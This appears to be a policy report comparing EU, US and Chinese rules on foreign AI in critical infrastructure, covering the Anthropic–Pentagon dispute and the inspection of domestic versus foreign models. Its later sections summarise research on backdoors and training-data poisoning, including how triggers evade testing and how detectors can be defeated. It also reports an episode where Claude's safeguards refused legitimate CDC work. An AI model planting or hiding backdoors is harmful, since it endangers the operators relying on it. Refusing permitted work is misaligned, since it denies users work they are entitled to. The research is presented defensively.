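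For AI, the exception for missing services may matter more. A control room that needs the most accurate model available might find that only an American provider sells it. The authority would have to show that no reasonable alternative exists and that it did not write its requirements to produce that result. Testing the alternatives on its own data would strengthen its case, so the exception gives authorities some reason to run the tests that the levels leave out.

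Private companies run much of Europe's telecom and power infrastructure, and the Act would not bind them at first. Those in the most critical sectors could carry out similar assessments voluntarily. The Commission could later make the assessments compulsory and specify what the companies must do about the risks. Parliament or the Council could block this by objecting within two months, or five if they asked for more time. The Commission also expects many private firms in regulated industries to adopt the public sector's requirements without being required to.

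### Extra points for European suppliers

The rule on buying AI systems is separate from the four levels and much milder. When authorities buy "innovative" cloud services or AI systems, they would have to give bidders credit for contributing to the European cloud and AI industry. A bidder could earn this credit by using models, other software or hardware developed in the EU, or by strengthening European supply chains. Under the proposal, the credit must not decide the contract. The recitals, which explain the law but are not binding, suggest a maximum of 15 points out of 120.

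Fifteen points can still decide a close contest. Suppose an American system scores 95 of the remaining 105 points for price and quality, and a European one scores 81. If the European bidder gets all 15 extra points and the American bidder none, the European system wins by 96 to 95. In practice the difference in extra points would often be smaller, because a foreign company with European laboratories could earn some of them. The proposal allows, but does not require, authorities to limit the risk to safety by setting a minimum standard of accuracy that every bidder must meet before any points are counted.

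### EU rules on behaviour and on suppliers

The EU regulates the behaviour of AI systems through the AI Act, adopted in 2024. It applies in the same way to European, American and Chinese systems on the EU market. The European Commission notes in its cloud proposal that the Act "does not cover aspects of sovereignty".

Under the AI Act, a system is high-risk if its provider intends it as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The provider must manage the system's risks throughout its life, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. The system must be accurate and robust enough for its purpose, and resist attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs crafted to mislead it. The organisation that uses it must monitor its operation, keep its logs for at least six months and assign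 competent people to supervise it.

These duties come much closer to a safety test than anything in the four assurance levels, but they do not apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Even then, most providers of infrastructure systems will assess their own compliance. Developers of the most powerful general models already have separate duties to evaluate those models and reduce serious risks, and the EU plans to build up its own capacity to evaluate them.

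The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, points out that these uses are also the most likely to need the top assurance level. The EU would therefore set its strictest requirements on control of the cloud in the one sector where it has no rules on how AI behaves. A defence ministry might have to keep foreign companies out of its cloud completely, but no EU rule would require anyone to check whether the image-recognition model on that cloud could tell a tank from a tractor. The ministry would presumably set its own tests.

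In January 2026, the Commission also proposed a revision of the Cybersecurity Act that would let the EU identify high-risk suppliers, partly by the laws and conduct of their home countries, and restrict their products in critical sectors. Mobile networks are the clearest target. Like India's trusted-source rules for telecom, the revision would let officials exclude a supplier without first finding a flaw in its product. It might also restrict some foreign software that a European-owned cloud could otherwise offer at level 3. It is less certain to cover models that anyone can download for free, because they involve no supply contract for officials to block.

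### A risk assessment for the grid operator

The cloud rules may not bind the state-owned grid operator that wants a control-room assistant. They cover public authorities and certain public bodies, but EU procurement law excludes bodies of an industrial or commercial character from that group. A grid company that charges for its services and bears its own losses may be too commercial to qualify, even if the state owns every share. The assessment would then be voluntary for now, as it is for a private operator.

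If the company does qualify, its government would start with the data. Live readings and switching plans reveal where the network is weakest, so unlawful foreign access would be serious. A sudden loss of the assistant would matter less, as long as the dispatchers can still do the work themselves. They might not be able to after five years of relying on it, so the result could change when the government repeats the assessment, as it must every two years. A government could reasonably choose level 2 or level 3.

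At level 2, an American company could supply a frontier model through a European subsidiary. The subsidiary would have to show that the US government could not use the parent company to cut off the service. That would be hard if the subsidiary did not have its own copy of the weights and a permanent licence, or if every new version needed an American export permit.

At level 3, a European-owned cloud would have to run the model, but the model itself could come from elsewhere. The cloud company might offer a model from France's Mistral AI that the operator had tested for months on recorded alarms, or a Chinese open-weight model that nobody had tested for grid work. Both services could get the same grade, provided the software around the Chinese model passed its audits and the company had a plan for replacing that model. The American service would get a lower grade, even if its model made the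 fewest mistakes.

The AI Act might separate them after December 2027, if the assistant counts as a safety component. There is a fairly good case that a tool that proposes switching to protect an overloaded line is one, and a weaker case for a tool that only explains alarms. If the operator built the assistant itself from a downloaded model, it would have the provider's duties as well as the user's, including showing that the system is accurate and robust. Running the model on its own servers would free the operator from the assurance levels but not from these duties.

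### Too weak or too strict

Zuzanna Warso, of the think tank Open Future, and Kristina Irion argue in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) that the proposal is more likely to preserve the status quo than to reduce Europe's reliance on a few foreign companies. They say about 70% of public-sector activities would stay at level 1 without a risk assessment, and level 2 would still allow "sovereign cloud" services that involve the large American providers. They also fear that authorities outside the public-order list might be unable to demand more than level 1.

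The 70% figure matters less for critical infrastructure than for the public sector as a whole, since power and water control are among the activities most likely to be listed. Two of Warso and Irion's recommendations are more directly relevant to safety. One would extend the criteria to critical hardware. The other would make using several vendors the default, whereas the proposal only requires governments to consider it. A second vendor would help in any long outage, whether the cause was an embargo, a bankruptcy or a fire.

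European Parliament Research reports that other critics, mostly from outside the EU, consider the proposal discriminatory and worry about losing access to the European market. They have a point about levels 3 and 4, where an owner from an unapproved country disqualifies a provider however well it protects its customers. Hogan Lovells, by contrast, describes the proposal as risk-based and says it does not exclude foreign providers as such. That is true of the framework as a whole, but an American company could still be shut out of a level 4 contract because of its ownership.

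The European Commission replies that the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement allows the EU to restrict public procurement to protect public order, and that most public services would not need the highest levels. It bases its case on the EU's dependence on foreign providers. Three non-EU companies hold more than 70% of the European cloud market, while the share of EU providers fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. The Commission fears that foreign governments could use this position for espionage, sabotage or political pressure. Market shares alone do not show that this will happen, but the American directive on Fable 5, issued later in the same month as the proposal, showed how quickly a government can cut off foreign users of an AI service.

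Level 2, the lowest level that a government could assign to a critical activity, matters most to both sets of critics. The Commission writes in its recitals that the European versions of their services that cloud companies already sell "do not address the core sovereignty issues", because foreign law still applies to them. Yet a foreign-owned service with strong enough safeguards could qualify for level 2. If auditors approve services much like today's, little will change, as Warso and Irion argue. If auditors reject such services, American companies will lose even the critical contracts that the text leaves open to them. The outcome depends on what auditors accept as proof that a subsidiary could keep a service running after its parent's government ordered the parent to stop providing it.

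## What the United States and China ask

Most of the leading AI developers are American, so the US government has had little need to require domestic models. Its rules mostly exclude specific foreign suppliers, and they apply mainly to the government's own systems. China relies more on security reviews, purchasing guidelines and checks on models before release.

### American limits on foreign AI

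The American approach comes from telecom. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2019 barred federal agencies from buying certain equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese companies, and later from contracting with firms that use it. In June 2024 the Commerce Department went further and banned Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, from selling its software to anyone in the country.

Restrictions on Chinese AI models followed in January 2025, when the US Navy told its personnel not to use DeepSeek. States including Texas and New York soon banned it from government devices. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, signed in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to remove AI made by DeepSeek or High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, and bars contractors from using such AI in their work for the department. Officials can grant waivers, for example for research. Because the ban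 depends on the developer, it appears to cover even a downloaded copy on an air-gapped server, which sends no data to China. Government testers have reported security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models, but the ban would apply even without them.

The preference for American AI is weaker. In an April 2025 memo, the White House budget office told agencies to maximize their use of AI developed and produced in the United States, but the memo sets no price advantage and does not cover national security systems. The older Buy American Act gives domestic goods a price advantage, but it exempts commercial information technology.

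These bans on Chinese AI apply to government bodies and their contractors. A private power company that does no government work could run a Chinese model without breaking them. In December 2020 the Energy Department did bar utilities that supply critical defence sites from buying some Chinese grid equipment, but it withdrew the order four months later.

Two other laws let officials exclude a supplier case by case. Section 3252 dates from 2010 and covers the Pentagon's national security systems, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act dates from 2018. Lawfare found only one publicly reported use of either law before 2026, a September 2025 order that kept Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties, out of intelligence contracts. The Pentagon used both laws against an American company in March 2026.

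### The dispute over Claude

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million. National security users had their own version, Claude Gov, with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. Its terms still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the Pentagon asked the model.

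In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. This is an ordinary safety argument, in which a manufacturer warns that its product is unfit for a particular job. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address.

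At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but said that vendors would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise the Pentagon would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

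Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Formal designations followed within days, along with an order to remove Claude from the Pentagon's systems within 180 days.

Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had also led the negotiations, set out the reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable the model or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He also cited the contract restrictions, Anthropic's statements to the press, and a report that an Anthropic executive had questioned how a contractor used Claude in an operation. Based on media reports in the court record, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude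 Supply Label* (2026) identifies that operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

### Two courts

On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Judge Rita Lin held that the section covers covert acts, not an openly stated position on contract terms. Lin also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public views, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The government's own behaviour counted against it. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael told Amodei by email that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, and officials later discussed using Anthropic's Mythos model in sensitive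 work. The court set aside the designation and issued a permanent injunction, Techdirt reports, but noted that the Pentagon remains free to choose its AI suppliers.

The second case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, because Congress had given it sole authority to review exclusions under the 2018 act. In April the court refused to pause the exclusion while the case continued. MeriTalk reports that the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military AI during an active conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, for the majority, accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech but held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

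The two rulings can both stand because they apply different laws. The 2018 act refers to "any person", while section 3252 refers to an adversary. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law. For now, Claude is excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and excuses the lack of advance notice (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

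### The supplier's influence as the risk

The majority's argument depends on two verbs in the 2018 act, which covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the judges took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant it. On this reading, a developer that openly trains its model to refuse certain tasks creates a supply-chain risk. The court did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but said they were irrelevant.

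Anthropic replied that it has no back door or remote "kill switch". The court answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

Both points are true, but they concern different versions of the model. In the California case, the government submitted nothing to rebut evidence that a deployed copy of Claude does not change and that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down. Michael's fear of interference during an operation therefore has little support. Anthropic does decide how to train the next version, but the Pentagon and its cloud providers test it before approving it. If they disliked a new version, they could keep using the old one. It would fall behind newer models, which could become a serious handicap within a year, but they would have time to find another supplier.

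The majority's reasoning also applies to every company that trains its own models, including whichever one replaces Anthropic. In California, the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining objection was a lack of trust, based on the contract dispute and Anthropic's public criticism.

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that backed the government in the D.C. Circuit, makes a better case for the Pentagon than one based on sabotage. AFPI argues that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it means no harm. It also wants officials accountable to the public to make decisions about war. A minor episode in 2025 supports the first point. Safeguards in the commercial version of Claude led it to refuse some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which interfered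 with legitimate government work although neither side bore the other ill will, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem. But this kind of risk is mainly a reason to choose another supplier or negotiate a better contract, and the Pentagon could have done either without calling Anthropic a security risk.

Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, read the 2018 act as aimed at deceptive and subversive conduct. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. That pressure could make military AI less safe. Developers often know best how their models fail, and a developer that expects to lose its contracts for calling a model unfit for some task has a reason to keep quiet. The Pentagon could make up for that silence with its own tests, but it would have to find failures that the developer already knew about.

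The case also shows that meeting a sovereignty requirement may not give a government control over how it uses a model. An American company built and owned Claude, and the Pentagon or its contractors ran it. That would meet almost any rule on location, operation, ownership or origin, yet the Pentagon still said it lacked control. India could have the same dispute with Sarvam if the company refused some military use of its models. A government that wants the final say has to secure it in the contract, or build and run the model itself.

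### China's rules for infrastructure operators

Chinese law has had a category for operators of "critical information infrastructure" since 2017. This infrastructure includes important networks and systems in telecom, energy, transport, water, finance and the defence industry, and regulators in each sector decide which ones qualify. The operators must store important data in China and give priority to "secure and trustworthy" products. If a purchase might affect national security, the operator must apply to the Cyberspace Administration of China for a review before using the product. An operator that fails to do so can be fined up to ten times the purchase price.

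Foreign products can pass China's cybersecurity review. Officials consider whether someone could use the product to take control of the infrastructure or disrupt it, what would happen if supplies stopped, and whether politics, diplomacy or trade could cut those supplies off. The last test tends to count against American suppliers whenever the United States tightens its export rules. In May 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China announced that Micron, an American maker of memory chips, had failed a review because of serious security problems. Infrastructure operators had to stop buying its products. The agency published no technical findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether it found a flaw.

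The Chinese government applies more direct pressure through state spending and state-owned companies. Since December 2023 it has published lists of approved processors and operating systems that steer government buyers towards domestic products and leave out Intel and AMD. In 2022 it reportedly told state-owned companies, which run most of China's power and telecom networks, to replace foreign office software by 2027. In November 2025 Reuters reported that officials had required new state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips, and to remove foreign ones if construction was less than 30% complete.

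The pressure therefore applies to both the model and the chips and software it runs on. This gives a grid operator some protection against an American embargo on chips, which the EU's proposed cloud levels do not provide because they leave out hardware.

### The safety checks

China requires tests of how models behave, mainly for services offered to the public. Since August 2023, a company has had to complete a security assessment and register its model before launching a service that could influence public opinion. The national cybersecurity standards committee set out the details in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025.

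The 2024 document lists 31 risks. Eight concern political and social content, such as incitement against the state, and nine concern discrimination. Twelve concern commercial misconduct and the rights of individuals. The last two, inaccurate and unreliable answers, apply to uses with higher security needs, such as automated control and critical information infrastructure.

A developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers all 31 risks. In a sample of 1,000, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The document recommends at least 50 questions for each of the political and discrimination risks, but only 20 for each of the others. A developer could therefore cover both accuracy risks with 40 questions, 2% of the minimum bank. Even a perfect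 score on those 40 would be weak evidence about a grid assistant, because a model that erred on 5% of such questions would have about a one in eight chance of getting them all right.

An operator's internal assistant may not need to pass even this test. The 2023 rules exempt organisations that use generative AI without offering it to the public. State Grid, which runs most of China's power network, has its own power-industry model, Guangming. A version used only by its dispatchers would probably be exempt. But since January 2025, regulations on power control systems have required operators to separate the networks that control equipment from office networks. This makes it hard to connect any remote model, Chinese or foreign, to the controls.

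For public services, the checks also limit the use of foreign models. The 2024 document requires a company building on another developer's model to choose one that the authorities have registered, and American developers have not registered theirs.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim is to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

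The effect on a foreign operator would depend on how it gets the model. The draft exempts technology that is already public, so a utility that runs a published Chinese open-weight model could keep using it. Future open-source releases would go through a simplified licensing process, which might delay them or let officials hold some back. The draft would cover a Chinese company that wanted to install a restricted, unpublished model in a data centre abroad, but it would not restrict access through a website, an app or an API.

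Under the draft, a foreign grid operator could freely send questions to a restricted model in China, but its supplier would need permission to place a copy on the operator's own servers, even though a local copy would give the operator more control.

### What triggers a restriction

| Measure | Status | Main trigger | Test of AI behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| US defence ban on DeepSeek | In force | Developer | No |
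| US preference for American AI | Guidance to agencies | Origin | No |
| Exclusion of Anthropic | In force, rehearing sought | Conduct, in refusing a contract term | Not as part of the decision |
| Chinese review of infrastructure purchases | In force | Possible effect on national security | Not specified |
| Chinese pressure for domestic chips and software | Buying lists and reported instructions | Origin | No |
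| Chinese checks on public AI services | In force | Offering a service to the public | Yes, mainly of content |
| Chinese export controls | Draft | Type of technology | None reported |

Ownership matters less in either country than in the EU's proposal, under which an auditor may examine a shareholder with a 5% stake. American bans on Chinese AI are based on who developed it, while the case against Anthropic was based on the company's conduct. Chinese officials reviewing a purchase can object to either the supplier's home government or its record. Capability matters most for exports. The Chinese draft singles out particular technologies, and the American directive of June 2026 stopped foreign use of Anthropic's most capable models.

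China requires a behaviour test before an AI service launches to the public, but a dispatcher's assistant can avoid it. The Pentagon tests models before use, but that testing did not help Anthropic. The record in the California case contains no explanation of why those tests would have missed the hidden biases or drift that Michael feared.

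## Whether a home-built model is easier to inspect

Emil Michael called Claude a black box even though an American company had built it and the Pentagon had tested it. To learn about a model, inspectors depend mainly on what its developer hands over, and a domestic developer can hold back as much as a foreign one.

### What an inspector can check

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) describes three kinds of access. With black-box access, an inspector can only ask the model questions and see its answers. White-box access adds the weights and the model's internal activity, so the inspector can study how the model reaches an answer, retrain it, or attack it more effectively. The third kind is access to records of how the developer made and tested the model, which help an inspector scrutinise the development process and choose better tests.

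| Access | What the inspector has | What it allows | Who can give it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | A connection to the model | Measuring errors and trying jailbreaks | Anyone who sells or runs the model |
| Weights | A copy of the model | Reading internal activity, retraining, scanning for backdoors | The developer; anyone can download an open-weight model |
| Training record | Data, code, logs and saved versions | Tracing where a behaviour came from, checking how the developer built the model | The developer, by choice or under a legal duty |

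Auditors can still learn a lot from a model's answers alone. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls this black-box access the minimum for an audit, partly because the results reflect how the system would behave in practice. A grid operator can measure how often an assistant misreads alarms with only a connection to the model and a good set of recorded alarms.

Suppose the operator is choosing among three models. A domestic start-up and an American company each sell remote access to their model and keep the weights, while a Chinese developer publishes its weights for anyone to download. The operator's engineers could examine the Chinese model most closely, and they would see no more of the domestic model than of the American one.

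Fewer developers publish full training records. The developers of Pythia, a family of open models, published their complete code and saved versions from throughout training. Outsiders in any country can restart the training from the halfway point, as Souly, Rando and colleagues did in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). Most developers publish much less, so an inspector usually needs a law or contract that requires them to share their records.

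Easier inspection is the best argument for a domestic developer. An Indian court can order a company in Bengaluru to hand over its training logs and punish it for refusing, but it has little power over a company in Hangzhou. Officials would first have to create a legal duty to hand over the logs, though, and nothing reported about India's plan includes one. A government can also require foreign companies to allow inspection as a condition of selling in its market, as Britain did with the Chinese telecom company Huawei.

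### Why testing cannot rule out a backdoor

Ordinary errors show up quickly in tests. If a model misreads one alarm in 50, a trial on 300 recorded alarms will almost certainly reveal the problem. Backdoors are harder to find because the person who plants one can choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to use.

Suppose testers draw inputs at random from a pool in which a share *p* contain the trigger. Each test misses it with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent tests find it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a million, 10,000 tests have about a 1 per cent chance of finding it. Testers would need about three million tests for a 95 per cent chance.

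A computer that ran one test a second could finish three million in 35 days, which is feasible for a control-room system. But the attacker can make *p* far smaller. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases, and testing them all at that speed would take about four million years. The calculation also holds only if testers recognise the bad behaviour. They might not if the model proposes a switching action that looks reasonable but overloads a line two steps later.

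Triggers are sometimes easier to hit than this suggests. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that partial or garbled versions of a trigger often work too, and that in some models a single fragment is enough. Other triggers are harder to find because they are not fixed phrases. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) notes that an attacker could use an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

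An operator can also make a backdoor harder to use, even without finding it. An attacker whose backdoor is triggered by a rare phrase still has to get that phrase to the assistant, perhaps in a fault report or a supplier's manual. If the assistant reads only sensor data and text from the operator's own staff, an outsider has few ways to do this. This precaution works equally well for foreign and domestic models, but it would not stop a backdoor triggered by conditions on the grid.

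### Who could plant one

Building a model domestically reduces the risk that a foreign developer will plant a backdoor, whether by choice or on its government's orders. It protects much less against outsiders who tamper with the training data.

Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, measured how many malicious documents an outsider would need to add to a model's training data to plant a backdoor. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish when its input contained the trigger, but 100 were not. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of their training data, but the attack was no less effective.

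Researchers had previously generally assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would protect large models because the attacker would need to supply more of it. Souly and colleagues conclude that attacks may become easier as models grow, because developers collect text from more places while the attacker's task stays about the same.

Their results do not show that anyone has poisoned a model now on sale. The behaviour they planted was simple, and they did not test whether it would survive the safety training that developers usually add later. In a separate experiment with Pythia, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. Even the largest of the 72 models is small by current standards, so the figure of 250 may not hold for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

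Still, a developer in India or France that trains on the public web faces much the same threat as one in California. A few hundred bad documents would be very hard to find in a collection as large as the one behind India's EKA-1. A utility could avoid the problem by training a small forecasting model entirely on its own measurements, but it doesn't have enough text of its own to train a capable language model from scratch.

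Some weaknesses arise without anyone planting them. Reese and colleagues describe "natural" Trojans, which appear when a model learns a false shortcut from data no one has tampered with, such as always associating cows with grass. An attacker who discovers the shortcut can exploit it like a planted trigger. A domestic developer's good intentions do not prevent this.

### Searching inside the model

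Once inspectors have the weights, they can look for a backdoor directly. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began a large programme on this in 2020, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* is its final report. The research teams mainly tried two approaches. One was to look for statistical oddities in the weights, which is fast but much less effective on large models than on small ones. The other was to work backwards to find an input that triggers the bad behaviour, which was arguably more successful but needs a lot of computing power.

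Reese and colleagues call today's large language models an "unsolved security challenge". Backdoor detectors that work on image models often fail on language models, and nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be certain the model is clean. They recommend that organisations using AI in critical roles set up dedicated teams to attack their own models, track where models come from, and monitor them in use.

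Newer methods do better on language models, though mostly on small ones. Microsoft's scanner, released in February 2026, relies partly on the fact that poisoned models tend to repeat fragments of the data used to poison them. It then checks whether the suspicious fragments dominate the model's attention and make its answers unusually predictable. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports few false alarms.

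The scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot check a model that an operator can only access remotely. It also works best when the trigger always produces the same response. A backdoor in a grid assistant would probably be harder to detect, because a harmful switching proposal would vary with the state of the network. Microsoft advises against treating the scanner as a complete solution.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, September 2026) describes a method that does not depend on fixed responses. The method trains a trusted model to imitate a suspect model's internal activity on about ten thousand ordinary prompts, then runs both models on a wider range of prompts to find where the imitation fails. A large gap between the two models' activity suggests that the suspect is doing something it did not do on the ordinary prompts.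 Prompts on subjects close to the trigger also produce large gaps, so an inspector can get a clue without guessing the trigger itself.

The researchers tried this on models built from American and Chinese open weights, including Llama, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek. The method brought prompts related to the hidden behaviour towards the top of the list much more often than chance would. When they trained a model to evade the method, they could not hide the backdoor without weakening it. They could run the test regardless of the developer's nationality because they had the weights in every case.

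Their results depend on having suitable prompts. They used 5,180, mostly ordinary questions, and included a few groups related to the triggers because they expected any large collection to contain similar ones. That is reasonable for a trigger about Harry Potter, but an everyday collection would contain little that resembles a sequence of relay codes, so a grid operator would have to add prompts from its own alarms and procedures. The models were also small, mostly around 7 billion parameters.

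Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for a backdoor's trigger without running the suspect model. The method compares the suspect model with the original it was made from and with a few clean variants of that original. In tests on two small models, it identified part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary cases. But a developer who knew the method could defeat it without weakening the backdoor. The larger Sarvam model has nearly 300 times as many parameters as the smaller model Khilar tested.

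Khilar also collects earlier results that show how much detection can depend on model size. One method for detecting tampered add-ons to a model scored 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters but only 0.65 at 7 billion, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Among methods that run the model, the best found 36 of 41 backdoors with no false alarms. That is a good result for research, but the five it missed would still matter to an operator.

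*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studies how backdoors work inside models whose developers planted harmless triggers for research during the first stage of training. If such backdoors use the model's normal machinery, methods that search for unusual internal activity may miss them. Haselhorst and colleagues mostly tested backdoors added at a later stage, so their success may not carry over to those planted in the first.

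*LLM Forensics* (2026) examines how to disable a backdoor after someone finds it. It studthe case of triggers that make a model continue an English text in French or German. Some internal features recognised the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the change of language. Suppressing certain other features did stop the change. An engineer who removes only the features that recognise a trigger could therefore leave the backdoor working.

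Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, for one class of networks, a developer can plant a backdoor that nobody can detect, even with access to all the weights. A scan that finds a trigger is strong evidence against a model, but a clean scan of a large language model is only modest reassurance.

### Britain's inspection of Huawei

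Britain has scrutinised one foreign supplier, Huawei, much more closely than most domestic ones. In November 2010, under an agreement with the government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei owned the centre and supplied its own source code for inspection there. The roughly 40 staff needed high-level British security clearance, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority, approved their work programme. The accountants Ernst & Young checked each year that Huawei's headquarters did not interfere.

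*Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) advised that the risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated". By 2018 the Oversight Board, which included officials, telecom companies and Huawei, was giving only "limited assurance".

One reason was that the inspectors could not be sure the code they were reading matched the software running in the network. Programmers write source code, and other software turns it into a binary, the file that the equipment actually runs. To show that the two match, inspectors must rebuild the binary from the source and compare it with the one in the network. If they do not match, even a perfect audit of the source code reveals little about the network. The trade site Commsrisk reports that the 2018 review identified possible differences between the examined and installed software as a security issue.

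The problem took years to fix. In 2019 the centre produced five reports on it, alongside 42 evaluations of individual products. In 2020, a decade after the centre opened, Huawei supplied code for eight builds that inspectors could match to the finished product, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021). Huawei promised to do the same, from that December, for all official releases of the network products it sold in Britain.

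The inspectors mostly found bad engineering. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* describes "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's approach to software and security. In one case, poorly written code left critical weaknesses in equipment that users could reach. In another, Huawei relied on an old operating system whose maker was about to end normal support. Li and Soo report in *UK chides Huawei equipment security flaws, rules out Chinese state* that the previous year's review had ruled out Chinese state interference as the cause of the defects.

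Huawei repaired the weaknesses that the centre reported in 2020, though at the end of that year it and the operators still had to deal with a quarter of the circuit boards that used the old operating system. Inspection had got individual flaws fixed, but the HCSEC Oversight Board saw "no overall improvement" in the quality of the company's software during the year.

Ten years of work by cleared experts produced only limited assurance about Huawei's products, and people who distrust foreign suppliers can fairly point to that. But the defects the experts found could just as easily occur in domestic products. British officials probably knew more about the faults in Huawei's code than about those in equipment from suppliers they trusted and examined less.

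American policy then made the inspections harder. The United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019 and tightened the restrictions in 2020, which slowed the centre's work and forced it to move to a new legal entity. The NCSC feared it could no longer provide enough assurance for some products and advised operators to stop buying them. The British government then decided to remove Huawei from the country's 5G networks by 2027. AI inspections could be disrupted in the same way if a foreign government restricted the supplier's chips or software.

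Checking which version is running can be easier with AI. An operator that holds the weights can calculate a short digital fingerprint of the file and confirm that it matches the one inspectors tested. An operator with only remote access has to trust the provider. Confirming that the weights came from the recorded training is much harder. The closest equivalent to rebuilding Huawei's software would be training the model again, which could cost about as much as the first time. Saved intermediate versions like Pythia's let inspectors repeat a short stretch of training instead, but few developers provide them.

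The source-code audits in the EU's proposed cloud levels and India's telecom equipment tests could uncover the kind of bad engineering that Britain found at Huawei, but only in the software around a model.

### When a domestic model has foreign parts

South Korea has had to decide in public what counts as a domestic model. In 2025 its science ministry launched a competition to develop models that could rival those of the United States and China, and chose five teams. The ministry required each team to design and train its own model. According to Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project*, a foreign model with extra training would not qualify, however well it performed.

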